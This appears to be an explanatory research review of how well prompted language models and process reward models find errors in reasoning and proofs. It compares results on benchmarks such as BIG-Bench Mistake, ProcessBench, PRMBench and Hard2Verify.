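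GPT-4's scores varied widely by task, which its averages don't show. Compared with giving plain yes-or-no verdicts, writing out its reasoning about each step raised its score on tracking objects to 90.7% but lowered its score on logical deduction from 67.7% to 10.3%. Across the models with complete results, checking step by step also led to more rejections of sound chains. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra verdict is another chance for a false alarm. These rejections barely affect overall accuracy, because roughly nine chains in ten contain an error. On logical deduction, only 6 of the 300 chains are sound, so a checker that accepted everything would score 2%, which is what GPT-3.5-Turbo scored when it read whole chains.

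In the second test, the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the first error in its own chains. The model generated a different step at that point and continued from there. As a control, they repeated the procedure from a randomly chosen step. The table shows how many of the wrong answers became right.

| Task | True error location | Random location |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% |
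| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% |
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% |

Knowing the error's location helped on every task, and it made at most 11.4% of the correct answers wrong. This supports the view that finding errors was the main obstacle. The phrase "can correct them" is a little too strong, however, because more than half of the wrong answers stayed wrong on every task. The model also didn't need to understand its mistake, since it tried again from the last correct step without any prompt telling it that something was wrong.

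The result suggested that a sufficiently accurate separate error-finder could make self-correction work. Tyen and colleagues simulated error-finders of varying quality and estimated that on most tasks the gains would outweigh the losses at an accuracy of about 60% to 70%. The accuracy needed depends on how often the model is right to begin with, because a model that is nearly always right has more correct answers that could be changed to wrong ones. They then trained a small version of PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks and tested it on the fifth, leaving out a different task each time. It beat the much larger PaLM 2 on four of the five tasks, but its scores ranged from 6% to 38%, far below the estimated 60% to 70%.

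This is an early but narrow source for the claim that trained verifiers are better than prompted models. The prompted model was PaLM 2, which read whole reasoning chains. GPT-4 with the same prompt beat the trained verifier on four of the five tasks. A year later, Zheng and colleagues found that existing process reward models (PRMs) did worse than prompted critics on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

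Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, reviewed the wider literature up to May 2024 and also concluded that the bottleneck was producing reliable feedback. They found no convincing case in which a model had improved its answers to general tasks using only feedback that it had been prompted to give itself. Self-correction worked under more favorable conditions:

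- An outside source supplied reliable feedback. Examples include a program that runs the model's code and a proof assistant such as Lean.
- Developers had trained the model to give feedback, often on more than 100,000 examples.
- The task was unusually easy to check. If a model has to combine four numbers to make 24, for instance, it can check an attempt by doing the arithmetic. A list of politicians born in New York is also easier to check than to write, because the model can look at one name at a time.

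Kamoi and colleagues found that, for the models of the time, recognizing a mistake was easier than avoiding it, but only on certain tasks. This limits a common argument for using models as critics, which assumes that recognizing a mistake is the easier task in general.

### Models as graders

Two further benchmarks tested whether models could mark a solution the way a teacher would. *MR-GSM8K* (2023) contains 2,999 pairs of grade-school questions and solutions. The model has to decide whether each solution is correct and, if it isn't, locate the first error and explain it. The "MR-Score" combines results on all three tasks, so it isn't comparable with the accuracies above.

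Without worked examples, GPT-4-Turbo had an MR-Score of 50.5 and located the first error in 48.8% of flawed solutions. With three examples, those figures rose to 53.0 and 51.7%. The same model had answered 91.5% of the GSM8K questions correctly in the tests by Huang and colleagues. The two sets of questions are not identical, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a model could be much better at solving such problems than at grading other solutions to them. Models specialized in mathematics scored close to zero, so training a model to solve problems evidently didn't teach it to grade solutions.

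In *MR-Ben* (2024), Zeng and colleagues extended this approach to 5,975 questions in physics, chemistry, logic, coding and other subjects. Most models did poorly. On the benchmark's leaderboard, *Mr.Ben*, GPT-3.5-Turbo has an average MR-Score of 4.0 without a worked example, and the open models Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2-72B have 30.9 and 33.3. OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models did much better than many other leading models, which suggested that the general claims made in 2023 would not last.

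### Which claims survived

Language models can now find reasoning errors in the tasks that were first used as evidence that they couldn't. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026), von Recum, Girrbach and Akata ran BIG-Bench Mistake on newer models, including the open reasoning model QwQ-32B and OpenAI's o3, both from 2025. The GPT-4 scores they list for comparison match its 2023 results for reading whole chains, its weakest method overall. The table adds GPT-4's best score on each task with any of the three prompts.

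| Task | GPT-4, whole chain | GPT-4, best prompt | QwQ-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 35.0% | 44.3% | 53.2% | 64.3% |
| Tracking objects | 62.3% | 90.7% | 94.6% | 92.0% |
| Logical deduction | 40.7% | 67.7% | 66.9% | 82.7% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 44.0% | 44.0% | 90.3% | 91.0% |
| Closing brackets | 17.1% | 44.3% | 66.7% | 88.7% |

o3 was clearly ahead of GPT-4 on four tasks, even though GPT-4 had its best prompts and o3 had no worked examples to follow. But another reasoning model, DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Llama-70B, did not improve on GPT-4, scoring only 25.0% on logical deduction and 29.2% on word sorting. Some of the progress also came from models that were not trained to reason at length. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct scored 76.0% on multistep arithmetic, and *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports an MR-Score of 55.6 on MR-GSM8K for the open model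 Qwen2.5-32B, slightly above GPT-4-Turbo's.

The claim that models cannot correct their own reasoning now needs qualifying too. Von Recum and colleagues interrupted models partway through logic problems they had already solved and inserted a wrong step. QwQ-32B still reached the right answer 99.8% of the time, and 99.1% after five such interruptions. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports similar recovery in models without training in long reasoning, which suggests that the 2023 tests missed an ability that was already developing. But these models were recovering from an error planted in the middle of a solution, while Huang and colleagues tested whether models could review a finished answer. A model may also find its own natural mistakes harder to notice than planted ones.

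The conditions that Kamoi and colleagues identified have held up better, because they allowed for models trained to give themselves feedback. In a later addition to their survey, they note that OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to recognize its own mistakes.

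## Do prompted models or process reward models find more errors in competition solutions?

When Zheng and colleagues published ProcessBench in December 2024, prompted general-purpose models found more errors than the process reward models (PRMs) then available. Developers have since trained much better PRMs, and the best of them beat the 2024 prompted models that answered without long reasoning. But none of the PRMs discussed below has matched o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024.

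### The first results on ProcessBench

The scores in this table are balanced F1 on the first-error task, for each of the benchmark's four sources of problems.

| Checker | Type | Average | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | PRM | 26.6 | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | PRM | 31.5 | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 |
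| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, human labels | 56.5 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 58.0 | 82.9 | 59.4 | 46.7 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 61.2 | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted | 61.9 | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Prompted, reasoning | 71.5 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 |
| o1-mini | Prompted, reasoning | 87.9 | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

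The five PRMs released by other developers averaged between 26.6 and 42.1. Zheng and colleagues used the human step labels in PRM800K to train the PRM that scored 56.5, leaving out any problem that also appears in ProcessBench.

Every checker in the table did worse on Olympiad problems than on grade-school ones, but some dropped much more than others. Skywork-PRM-7B scored 50 points lower on Omni-MATH than on GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 26 points lower, and o1-mini scored 11 points lower. A badly chosen threshold explains little of Skywork's drop, since the best one for Omni-MATH would have raised its score there only from 21.0 to 23.1. A checker that picked steps at random could score about 13.

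The separate accuracies on Omni-MATH show what kinds of mistake the checkers made.

| Checker | Flawed solutions: named the right step | Sound solutions: accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 14.2% | 73.0% |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 14.0% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | 29.8% | 86.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 36.6% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.2% | 65.6% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 55.7% | 68.0% |
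| o1-mini | 74.8% | 91.7% |

Skywork-PRM-7B rejected more than half of the sound solutions and located the error in only one in seven flawed solutions. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct have almost the same balanced F1 on these problems, but GPT-4o located more errors and wrongly rejected 34% of sound solutions, compared with Qwen's 9%. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a false rejection does.

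This comparison favored the prompted models in two ways. The first is size. The PRMs had at most 8 billion parameters, while some of the prompted models had 70 billion or more. Zheng and colleagues built their PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialized in mathematics that scored only 19.9 when they prompted it as a critic. Training it on human labels raised its score to 56.5, well above the 45.5 of a prompted model from the same family with ten times as many parameters.

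The open prompted models' second advantage was more computation. Each checked every solution eight times, and the researchers took the most common verdict. They also tested single critiques with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most likely next word. Averaged over the four sources, those scores are 58.5 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, 55.1 for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 49.1 for QwQ-32B-Preview, so the PRM with human labels beat two of the three. QwQ's accuracy fell on both flawed and sound solutions, which is consistent with many of its critiques never reaching a usable verdict. o1-mini did not have this advantage, since its 87.9 came from one critique per solution.

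### Monte Carlo labelling

Human labels are expensive, so many developers have had software label the steps instead. The usual method is Monte Carlo labelling, which needs only problems with known final answers. Math-Shepherd and both RLHFlow models learned from labels of this kind. The method has four stages:

1. A model writes a solution, and a program splits it into steps.
2. For each step, a model takes in the problem and the solution up to and including that step, then writes several different continuations, each ending in a final answer.
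3. A program compares those answers with the known one.
4. The program turns the number of right answers into a label for the step.

If *c* of *K* continuations reach the right answer, the two common labels are:

soft label = c / K

hard label = 1 (correct) if c ≥ 1, and 0 (incorrect) if c = 0

The cosine chain shows how a wrong step can get a high score. The right answer is 152, and the first error is in step 2, which uses the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Suppose a model writes eight continuations from the end of step 1 and seven of them reach 152. Step 1 then gets a soft label of 0.875, which is reasonable for a correct step.

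The model writes eight continuations from the end of step 2, which wrongly states that cos 208° = cos(−28°). A capable model may notice that the first value is negative and the second positive, go back to cos 208° and derive 152 properly. If five of the eight do this, step 2 gets a soft label of 0.625 and a hard label of "correct". Those five continuations succeeded because they rejected the step, but the labeling method treats them as evidence that the step is correct.

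The opposite mistake happens when the model is too weak. If it repeats the false identity in all eight continuations from step 1, none of them reaches 152, and the method labels step 1 incorrect even though 568 − 360 is 208. A continuation can also build on a false step and still end at the right answer, as many of the Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench did. In all these cases the label measures how likely a particular model is to reach the right answer from that point, not whether the step is true.

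Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, measured how often these labels are wrong by comparing hard labels with the human ones in PRM800K. Across the seven Qwen models they used to write continuations, the two sets of labels agreed on only 61% to 67% of steps. Stronger models did not produce better labels. Agreement was 63% for a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters and 66% for a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. This makes sense if a stronger model fails less often after sound steps but also reaches the right answer more often after wrong ones.

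Their first remedy was to have a language model read the successful continuations and discount any that had corrected the step. Agreement with the human labels rose to between 67% and 71%. They then trained a PRM, used it to score its own training data, replaced labels that differed greatly from its scores, and trained again. On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 30.4 with the original labels, 44.3 after the first remedy and 57.4 after both. The final score is about the same as that of the PRM trained on human labels, but required no human labelling of steps.

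### Filtering the labels with a language model

Alibaba's Qwen team, which had also built ProcessBench, made the largest improvement in scalar PRMs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the team began with Monte Carlo labels and got poor results. They then trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on labels from different sources.

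| Source of step labels | Training solutions | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, the team's own data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language-model judge, the team's own data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels worked best for finding errors, even though the human-labeled set, PRM800K, was the smallest and its problems all came from MATH. The last column gives the share of right answers when each PRM chose among eight solutions to a problem. On that measure, the team's Monte Carlo labels did best and human labels did worse. Best-of-8 selection gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, so a PRM can do well by predicting which solutions will end in the right answer. Taking the most common of the eight answers gave 66.2%, better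 than any of the four PRMs.

The team addressed this by keeping only solutions for which two methods placed the first error at the same step. One method was Monte Carlo labelling, and the other was a judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which read the steps. In the cosine example, the judge might correctly identify step 2 as the first error. Monte Carlo labelling would mark step 2 as correct, and would mark step 3 as the first error if no continuation from there reached the right answer. The team would then exclude the solution from the training set.

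On the 860,000 solutions, filtering removed about 60% of the data, and the resulting PRM scored 46.3. This was much better than using Monte Carlo labels alone, but no better than using the judge's labels for everything. Zhang and colleagues got a larger gain by filtering 3 million samples down to 1.5 million. With hard labels, the ProcessBench score rose from 40.2 to 66.5. With soft labels, it rose only to 49.3, probably because soft labels give low scores to many correct steps when some continuations happen to fail. Without filtering, the PRM trained on all 3 million samples did no better than the one trained on 860,000.

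The finished models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scored 73.5 and 78.3. The smaller one beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, the prompted model that had filtered its labels, by 12 points, so training on the combined output of two unreliable labelling methods made it better at this task than its judge. Both also beat GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview, but the 72B model was nearly 10 points behind o1-mini. On Omni-MATH, the 72B model located 64.8% of the errors and accepted 78.8% of the sound solutions, while o1-mini located 74.8% and accepted 91.7%.

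These PRMs were also much better at catching flawed steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Zhang and colleagues tested several PRMs on the 259 such Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench. The 72B model located the error in 64.5% of them, almost the same rate as for flawed solutions in general. The PRM trained on human labels located 28.2%, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels located 1.2%. Some older PRMs seemed to base their scores mainly on the end of the solution. For four of them, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B and Skywork-PRM-7B, the last step had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions.

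### PRMs that write an analysis first

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a generative PRM that also checks steps by running code. For each step, the model writes an analysis and then a short Python program that tests the step. After the program runs, the model reads the output and gives a verdict of "Yes" or "No". For step 2 of the cosine chain, the program could compute cos 208° and cos(−28°), which are about −0.88 and 0.88.

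GenPRM's training labels come from a modified form of Monte Carlo labelling. Instead of requiring only that some continuation succeeds, Zhao and colleagues compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it:

relative progress = success rate after the step / success rate before the step

They count a step as correct if this ratio is at least 0.8. In the invented cosine example, the success rate was 0.875 before step 2 and 0.625 after it, a ratio of about 0.71, so this method would label step 2 incorrect, whereas the ordinary hard label marked it correct. The new labels raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score only modestly, from 73.2 with ordinary hard labels to 75.2. A stricter threshold, which counted a step as correct only if the success rate did not fall, lowered the score to 72.3, presumably because random variation then makes many sound steps look harmful.

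QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from 2025, wrote the analyses and programs for training. The researchers kept only solutions on which the Monte Carlo labels and a language-model judge agreed at every step, which left 23,000 examples. A model trained on the same data to answer "Yes" or "No" without first writing an analysis scored 60.0, while GenPRM scored 75.2. With eight analyses of each step, GenPRM reached 80.5, higher than the 78.3 scored by a scalar PRM ten times its size. GenPRM still scored 79.3 without the programs, so they contributed much less than the written analysis.

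Khalifa and colleagues used even less data, training their generative PRM, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 examples. Their study also helps explain why prompted reasoning models sometimes do badly. On the two Olympiad parts of ProcessBench, changing a few words of the prompt moved scores by up to 3 or 4 points. Many critiques contained no usable verdict because the model solved the problem itself instead of checking the solution, repeated itself indefinitely or ran out of space. Critiques that reached the right verdict were usually under 3,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while many of the wrong ones were 7,000 or 8,000 tokens long.

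Training on short, accurate critiques reduced these failures in three of the four models and raised scores in all four. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained over 70 points, so it must have started below 30. Much of that gain probably came from learning to finish with a verdict in the right format rather than from learning more mathematics. ThinkPRM also scored up to 8 points higher than scalar PRMs that the researchers had built from the same starting models and trained on about 712,000 human step labels. One of its weaknesses is that it tends to call later steps wrong once it has rejected an earlier one. This doesn't matter when the task is to find the first error, unless the first rejection was a mistake.

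### Letting the verifier read ahead

A scalar PRM usually scores each step using only the problem and the steps up to that point. A prompted critic on ProcessBench receives the whole solution, which gives it an advantage when a step makes sense only after reading later ones. For example, a solution may try a doubtful approach and then drop it, or state a fact whose purpose becomes clear later.

Zhang, Jiao and colleagues built a generative PRM that judges each step from the problem, the earlier steps with its own verdicts on them, the step itself and the rest of the solution (*GPRM*, November 2026). It checks whether the step fits what came before, whether later steps use it sensibly, whether it is valid in itself, and whether it still helps solve the original problem.

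The researchers trained GPRM in two stages. First, they used a much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to insert errors into correct solutions and write analyses of them, and trained GPRM to imitate those analyses. Then they trained GPRM on about 20,000 difficult cases from PRM800K, with a reward for each right verdict. PRM800K solutions stop at the first error, so the researchers used the larger model to write the missing endings and kept only those that led to a wrong answer.

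Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested whether reading ahead helps a model find errors by having it check solutions with and without the later steps. Without them, the model located the first error in 49.2% of cases, named the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, it named the wrong step in 15.7%. They attribute most of the improvement to the model no longer mistaking detours for errors when the solution later justifies them.

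Their tests on ProcessBench support this. After the first stage of training, the 4-billion-parameter version of GPRM scored 72.3 with all its inputs, 61.1 without its earlier verdicts and 56.3 without the later steps. The 16-point drop without later steps may overstate the value of reading ahead. If the researchers trained the model with later steps and withheld them only for the test, some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input. Later steps can also reveal an error indirectly, since an obviously wrong conclusion means something before it is wrong. That clue is legitimate when checking a finished solution, but it wouldn't help when the mistake is hard to see and the final answer is plausible.

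Reading ahead adds about 10% to the number of tokens when the solutions are already finished. Token use rose by 72% when a PRM guided a solver one step at a time, because the solver first had to complete every candidate step into a full solution.

After both stages, the 14-billion-parameter version, GPRM-14B, scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, above GPT-4o's 61.9 and below o1-mini's 87.9. On Omni-MATH, it trailed o1-mini mainly because it rejected more sound solutions. It located 72.5% of errors, close to o1-mini's 74.8%, but accepted only 78.3% of sound solutions, compared with 91.7%. On the grade-school problems in GSM8K, it located 62.3% of errors, fewer than the older Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's 72.0%. Its balanced F1 is almost the same on GSM8K as on Omni-MATH, so the steep fall with difficulty seen in the PRMs of 2024 is not inherent to trained verifiers.

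### Results by type of error

PRMBench shows which kinds of error verifiers miss, but GPT-4o inserted most of the errors, and models may find natural ones harder to detect. People scored 83.8 overall. The best models that Song and colleagues tested were Gemini 2.0 Thinking, an experimental reasoning model from Google, and o1-mini, both at 68.8. They ran o1-mini on only 394 of the 6,216 items to save money. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 68.2 and GPT-4o scored 66.8. The table also includes GPRM-14B, which scored 74.6 in its developers' own tests.

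| Type of item | People | Gemini 2.0 Thinking | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | GPRM-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant step | 80.2 | 68.5 | 50.4 | 69.5 |
| Circular reasoning | 81.7 | 63.8 | 58.8 | 64.8 |
| False statement | 84.8 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 80.3 |
| Contradiction between steps | 85.0 | 71.3 | 71.1 | 76.1 |
| Rule that doesn't apply here | 81.3 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.4 |
| False statement made with great confidence | 86.1 | 71.8 | 78.6 | 82.6 |
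| Missing condition | 81.6 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 65.9 |
| Subtly altered statement | 82.1 | 65.7 | 71.2 | 75.2 |
| Correct solution by another method | 96.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.5 |
| Overall | 83.8 | 68.8 | 68.2 | 74.6 |

Gemini and the Qwen PRM had nearly equal overall scores, but their results differed by kind of item. The PRM did much worse on redundant steps, unsurprisingly, because its training labels marked steps as correct or incorrect, and a redundant step can be correct. On the six kinds of item that involve a false or unsupported claim, the PRM scored higher than Gemini on four, the same on one and 0.2 points lower on the other. For finding only mathematical errors, the PRM was at least as good as the best prompted models of the time.

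Missing conditions were the hardest of those six kinds of error for all three models, but people did almost as well on them as on plain false statements. A verifier that checks whether a step's statements are true can easily overlook a condition the step omits, such as that a divisor must not be zero.

Most models also accepted too many flawed steps. Gemini 2.0 Thinking accepted 89.0% of sound steps but flagged only 49.8% of flawed ones. GPT-4o accepted fewer sound steps (82.9%) and flagged more flawed ones (58.2%). The PRM RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B accepted 95.0% of sound steps and flagged just 13.0% of flawed ones. Worked examples made little difference to the prompted models' results. GPT-4o scored 68.1 with no examples and 66.8 with two.

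GPRM's training may have raised its PRMBench score without making it equally good at finding natural errors, because the training data resembled the benchmark. The first stage used solutions in which a language model had planted errors, and the second used PRM800K, which is also the source of PRMBench's solutions. GPRM's lead over other PRMs is much smaller on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural, than on PRMBench.

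### Which baselines to trust

GPRM's developers report a gain of 5.4 points over strong baselines on ProcessBench, which is the lead of their 14B model (75.8) over R-PRM-7B (70.4), another generative PRM. Their table omits the two Qwen2.5-Math-PRM models, the larger of which scored 78.3, higher than GPRM-14B. It also lists GenPRM-7B at 74.3, while Zhao and colleagues report 75.2 for that model with one analysis and 80.5 with eight. GPRM-14B is twice the size of GenPRM-7B and scores 0.6 points above its single-analysis result.

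Other differences between papers look like copying errors. Zheng and colleagues report that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct located 43.3% of errors in MATH solutions and accepted 94.6% of sound ones, which gives a balanced F1 of 59.4. The paper on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM lists the acceptance rate as 83.2% but keeps the F1 of 59.4, although 43.3 and 83.2 would give 57.0. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues repeat the mistake. Three later papers also list Skywork-PRM-7B's accuracy on sound MATH solutions as 62.2% instead of the original 69.2%.

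Those two slips don't affect the overall scores, but a third does. The GPRM paper's PRMBench results list an overall score of 70.3 for Gemini 2.0 Thinking instead of 68.8. The row seems to have shifted by one column, because the original overall score appears under redundant steps. Papers also disagree about the size of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's training set. Zhao and colleagues list about 344,000 examples, while Xie and colleagues list 1.5 million. Both figures are far larger than GenPRM's 23,000.

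### Do the benchmarks still separate good verifiers?

The general-purpose models in these comparisons date from 2024 and early 2025. The newest with a ProcessBench score is QwQ-32B, which Zhao and colleagues list at 83.7, higher than every PRM discussed here. The 32-billion-parameter GenPRM, which was trained on QwQ-32B's critiques, scored 82.6 with eight analyses per step. So by early 2025, an open model with no training as a verifier could beat trained PRMs of the same size or larger. The GPRM paper of November 2026 still compares its models with GPT-4o and o1-mini, which are two years old and far behind current systems, so we can learn little from its results about how PRMs compare with the general-purpose models of late 2026.

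ProcessBench can still separate weaker verifiers, but its easier parts leave strong ones little room to improve. On GSM8K, o1-mini's percentages amount to about 23 mistakes on 207 flawed solutions and 4 on 193 sound ones. A newer model could improve by only a few dozen solutions, and some of those mistakes may be errors in the labels. Omni-MATH leaves more room, since o1-mini failed to name the labelled step in about 190 of 759 flawed solutions. But the human experts also disagreed most often about where the errors were in these solutions, so a model could lose credit for a reasonable choice. Differences of a few points between the strongest verifiers therefore mean less than the same differences between weaker ones.

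PRMBench leaves more room for improvement, since the best model scores 9 points below people. Part of that gap concerns redundant and circular steps, which are partly a matter of style. If some of the planted errors are not really errors, even an accurate checker may be unable to get a perfect score. High scores on these benchmarks don't guarantee similar results on harder material. On the first-error task in Hard2Verify, which uses solutions written by stronger models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B got less than half its ProcessBench score.

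## How well do models find errors in proofs written by strong models?

Most ProcessBench problems have a short final answer, and the open models that wrote the solutions date from 2024. For Hard2Verify, published in October 2025, Pandit and colleagues collected solutions from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three leading models of the time. Nearly half of the problems come from shortlists for the International Mathematical Olympiad. About 79% of the solutions are to open-ended problems, such as proofs, compared with about 10% in ProcessBench.

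Errors in these solutions can look like routine mathematics. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, give an example that a language model found. The solution concerns a sequence of whole numbers and needs to show that the differences between neighboring terms eventually become constant. It studies this equation:

rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0

The solution wrongly claims that every root except r = 1 has an absolute value below 1, and that the terms from those roots therefore shrink toward zero. Those roots all have absolute values above 1, whatever the value of k. For example, when k = 2, the equation factors as (r − 1)(r + 2) = 0, and the other root is −2. The terms from these roots grow, so the argument doesn't show that the differences become constant. Trying k = 2 is enough to expose the mistake, but a verifier has to think of testing the claim.

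### Scores on Hard2Verify

Pandit and colleagues tested 23 prompted critics and six process reward models (PRMs). The table gives balanced F1 for some of them on the benchmark's three tasks. The last column gives their ProcessBench scores, where available, for comparison with the first-error column.

| Verifier | Type | Each step | Whole solution | First error | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
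| GPT-5 | Prompted, reasoning | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B | Prompted, reasoning | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted, reasoning | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 | – |
| gpt-oss-20B | Prompted, reasoning | 70.9 | 83.3 | 45.3 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Prompted, reasoning | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 | – |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Prompted | 26.4 | 46.9 | 16.4 | 61.2 |
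| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Prompted | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.4 | 57.6 | 32.5 | 73.5 |
| UniversalPRM-7B | PRM | 60.3 | 41.5 | 26.0 | – |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 34.1 | 29.8 | 8.4 | 42.1 |

GPT-5 was the best verifier on all three tasks, but it scored 16 points lower at finding the first error than at labelling steps. It accepted 79% of sound solutions and found the first error in 63% of flawed ones.

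All five verifiers with a ProcessBench score did far worse on Hard2Verify. The published percentages imply that Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct accepted 41 of the 42 sound solutions but identified the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B did badly on both kinds of solution. On the half of the benchmark that the researchers apparently used for process reward models, it identified the first error in 23 of 82 flawed solutions and rejected 8 of 18 sound ones.

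About 3 points of the drop for the two prompted models arise because their ProcessBench scores combine eight critiques of each solution. The rest could come from stronger models writing the solutions, harder problems or stricter labels. Hard2Verify's annotators also marked a step as incorrect if it lacked sufficient justification. Because the two benchmarks differ in all these ways, comparing them can't show how much each contributes.

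A comparison within Hard2Verify suggests that how easily models catch errors depends on which model wrote the solution. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught flawed steps most easily in solutions by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers, which got only 4 of its 72 solutions entirely right. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble catching flawed steps in Gemini's solutions. The labelling rule could partly explain these differences, though, because a writer that goes wrong early produces many flawed steps that a verifier can flag after noticing one error.

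### What the scores mean for trained verifiers

The strongest general-purpose models in this test were more reliable than the trained verifiers. GPT-5's first-error score was almost twice that of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best PRM. Even gpt-oss-20B, an open reasoning model less than a third of that PRM's size, beat it by 8 points. The PRMs had some advantage because the researchers had tuned their thresholds on solutions from the same benchmark.

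Still, the PRM did better than 9 of the 23 prompted critics, most of which had no training in long reasoning. It scored more than twice as high as Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model of the same size and generation, so training as a verifier helped on these harder solutions. Its score differed from Claude Sonnet 4's by only two points, which is not meaningful with only 18 sound solutions in the test. The reverse claim, that prompting a general-purpose model is better than using a PRM, is therefore also too broad.

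The ranking of the PRMs also depends on the task. UniversalPRM-7B labelled steps about as well as Claude Sonnet 4, but was worse than both Qwen PRMs at finding the first error. All six PRMs were scalar, so these results don't cover generative PRMs or critics trained by reinforcement learning.

### Scores for newer models

Newer general-purpose models have not clearly improved on GPT-5's result for labelling steps. Wang, Singh and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the original Hard2Verify prompt and got a balanced F1 of 85.3, compared with GPT-5's 85.8, a difference well within the margin of error. The two models may find errors about equally well, or both may be near the highest score the labels allow.

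The researchers then wrote their own prompt, which has the model list specific defects, rate the severity of each and cite the steps involved. They counted a step as flawed if the model cited it for any defect of at least minor severity.

| Model | Step labelling with the new prompt (balanced F1) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.5 |
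| GLM-5.2 | 69.4 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was usually right when it flagged a step, but it flagged only 62.5% of the flawed steps. GLM-5.2 was the best single open model.

These scores are not directly comparable with the October 2025 ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 14 points lower than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but this doesn't show that Gemini became worse at checking proofs. A model that lists defects may mention only the original mistake, while Hard2Verify also counts every step that depends on it as incorrect. The change of prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 1.4 points, but it could have lowered other models' scores more. The study also doesn't include scores for naming the first error, the task on which GPT-5 had the most room to improve.

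### Right verdict, wrong step

A verifier can reject a flawed solution without finding the flaw. We can count how often this happened in Pandit and colleagues' results because they published whole-solution and first-error scores from the same set of step labels. The counts below are calculated from their percentages.

| Verifier | Flawed solutions rejected (of 158) | First error correct | Share of rejections with the correct step |
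|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 148 | 107 | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 143 | 81 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 126 | 81 | 64% |
| o3 | 120 | 72 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93 | 38 | 41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32 | 10 | 31% |

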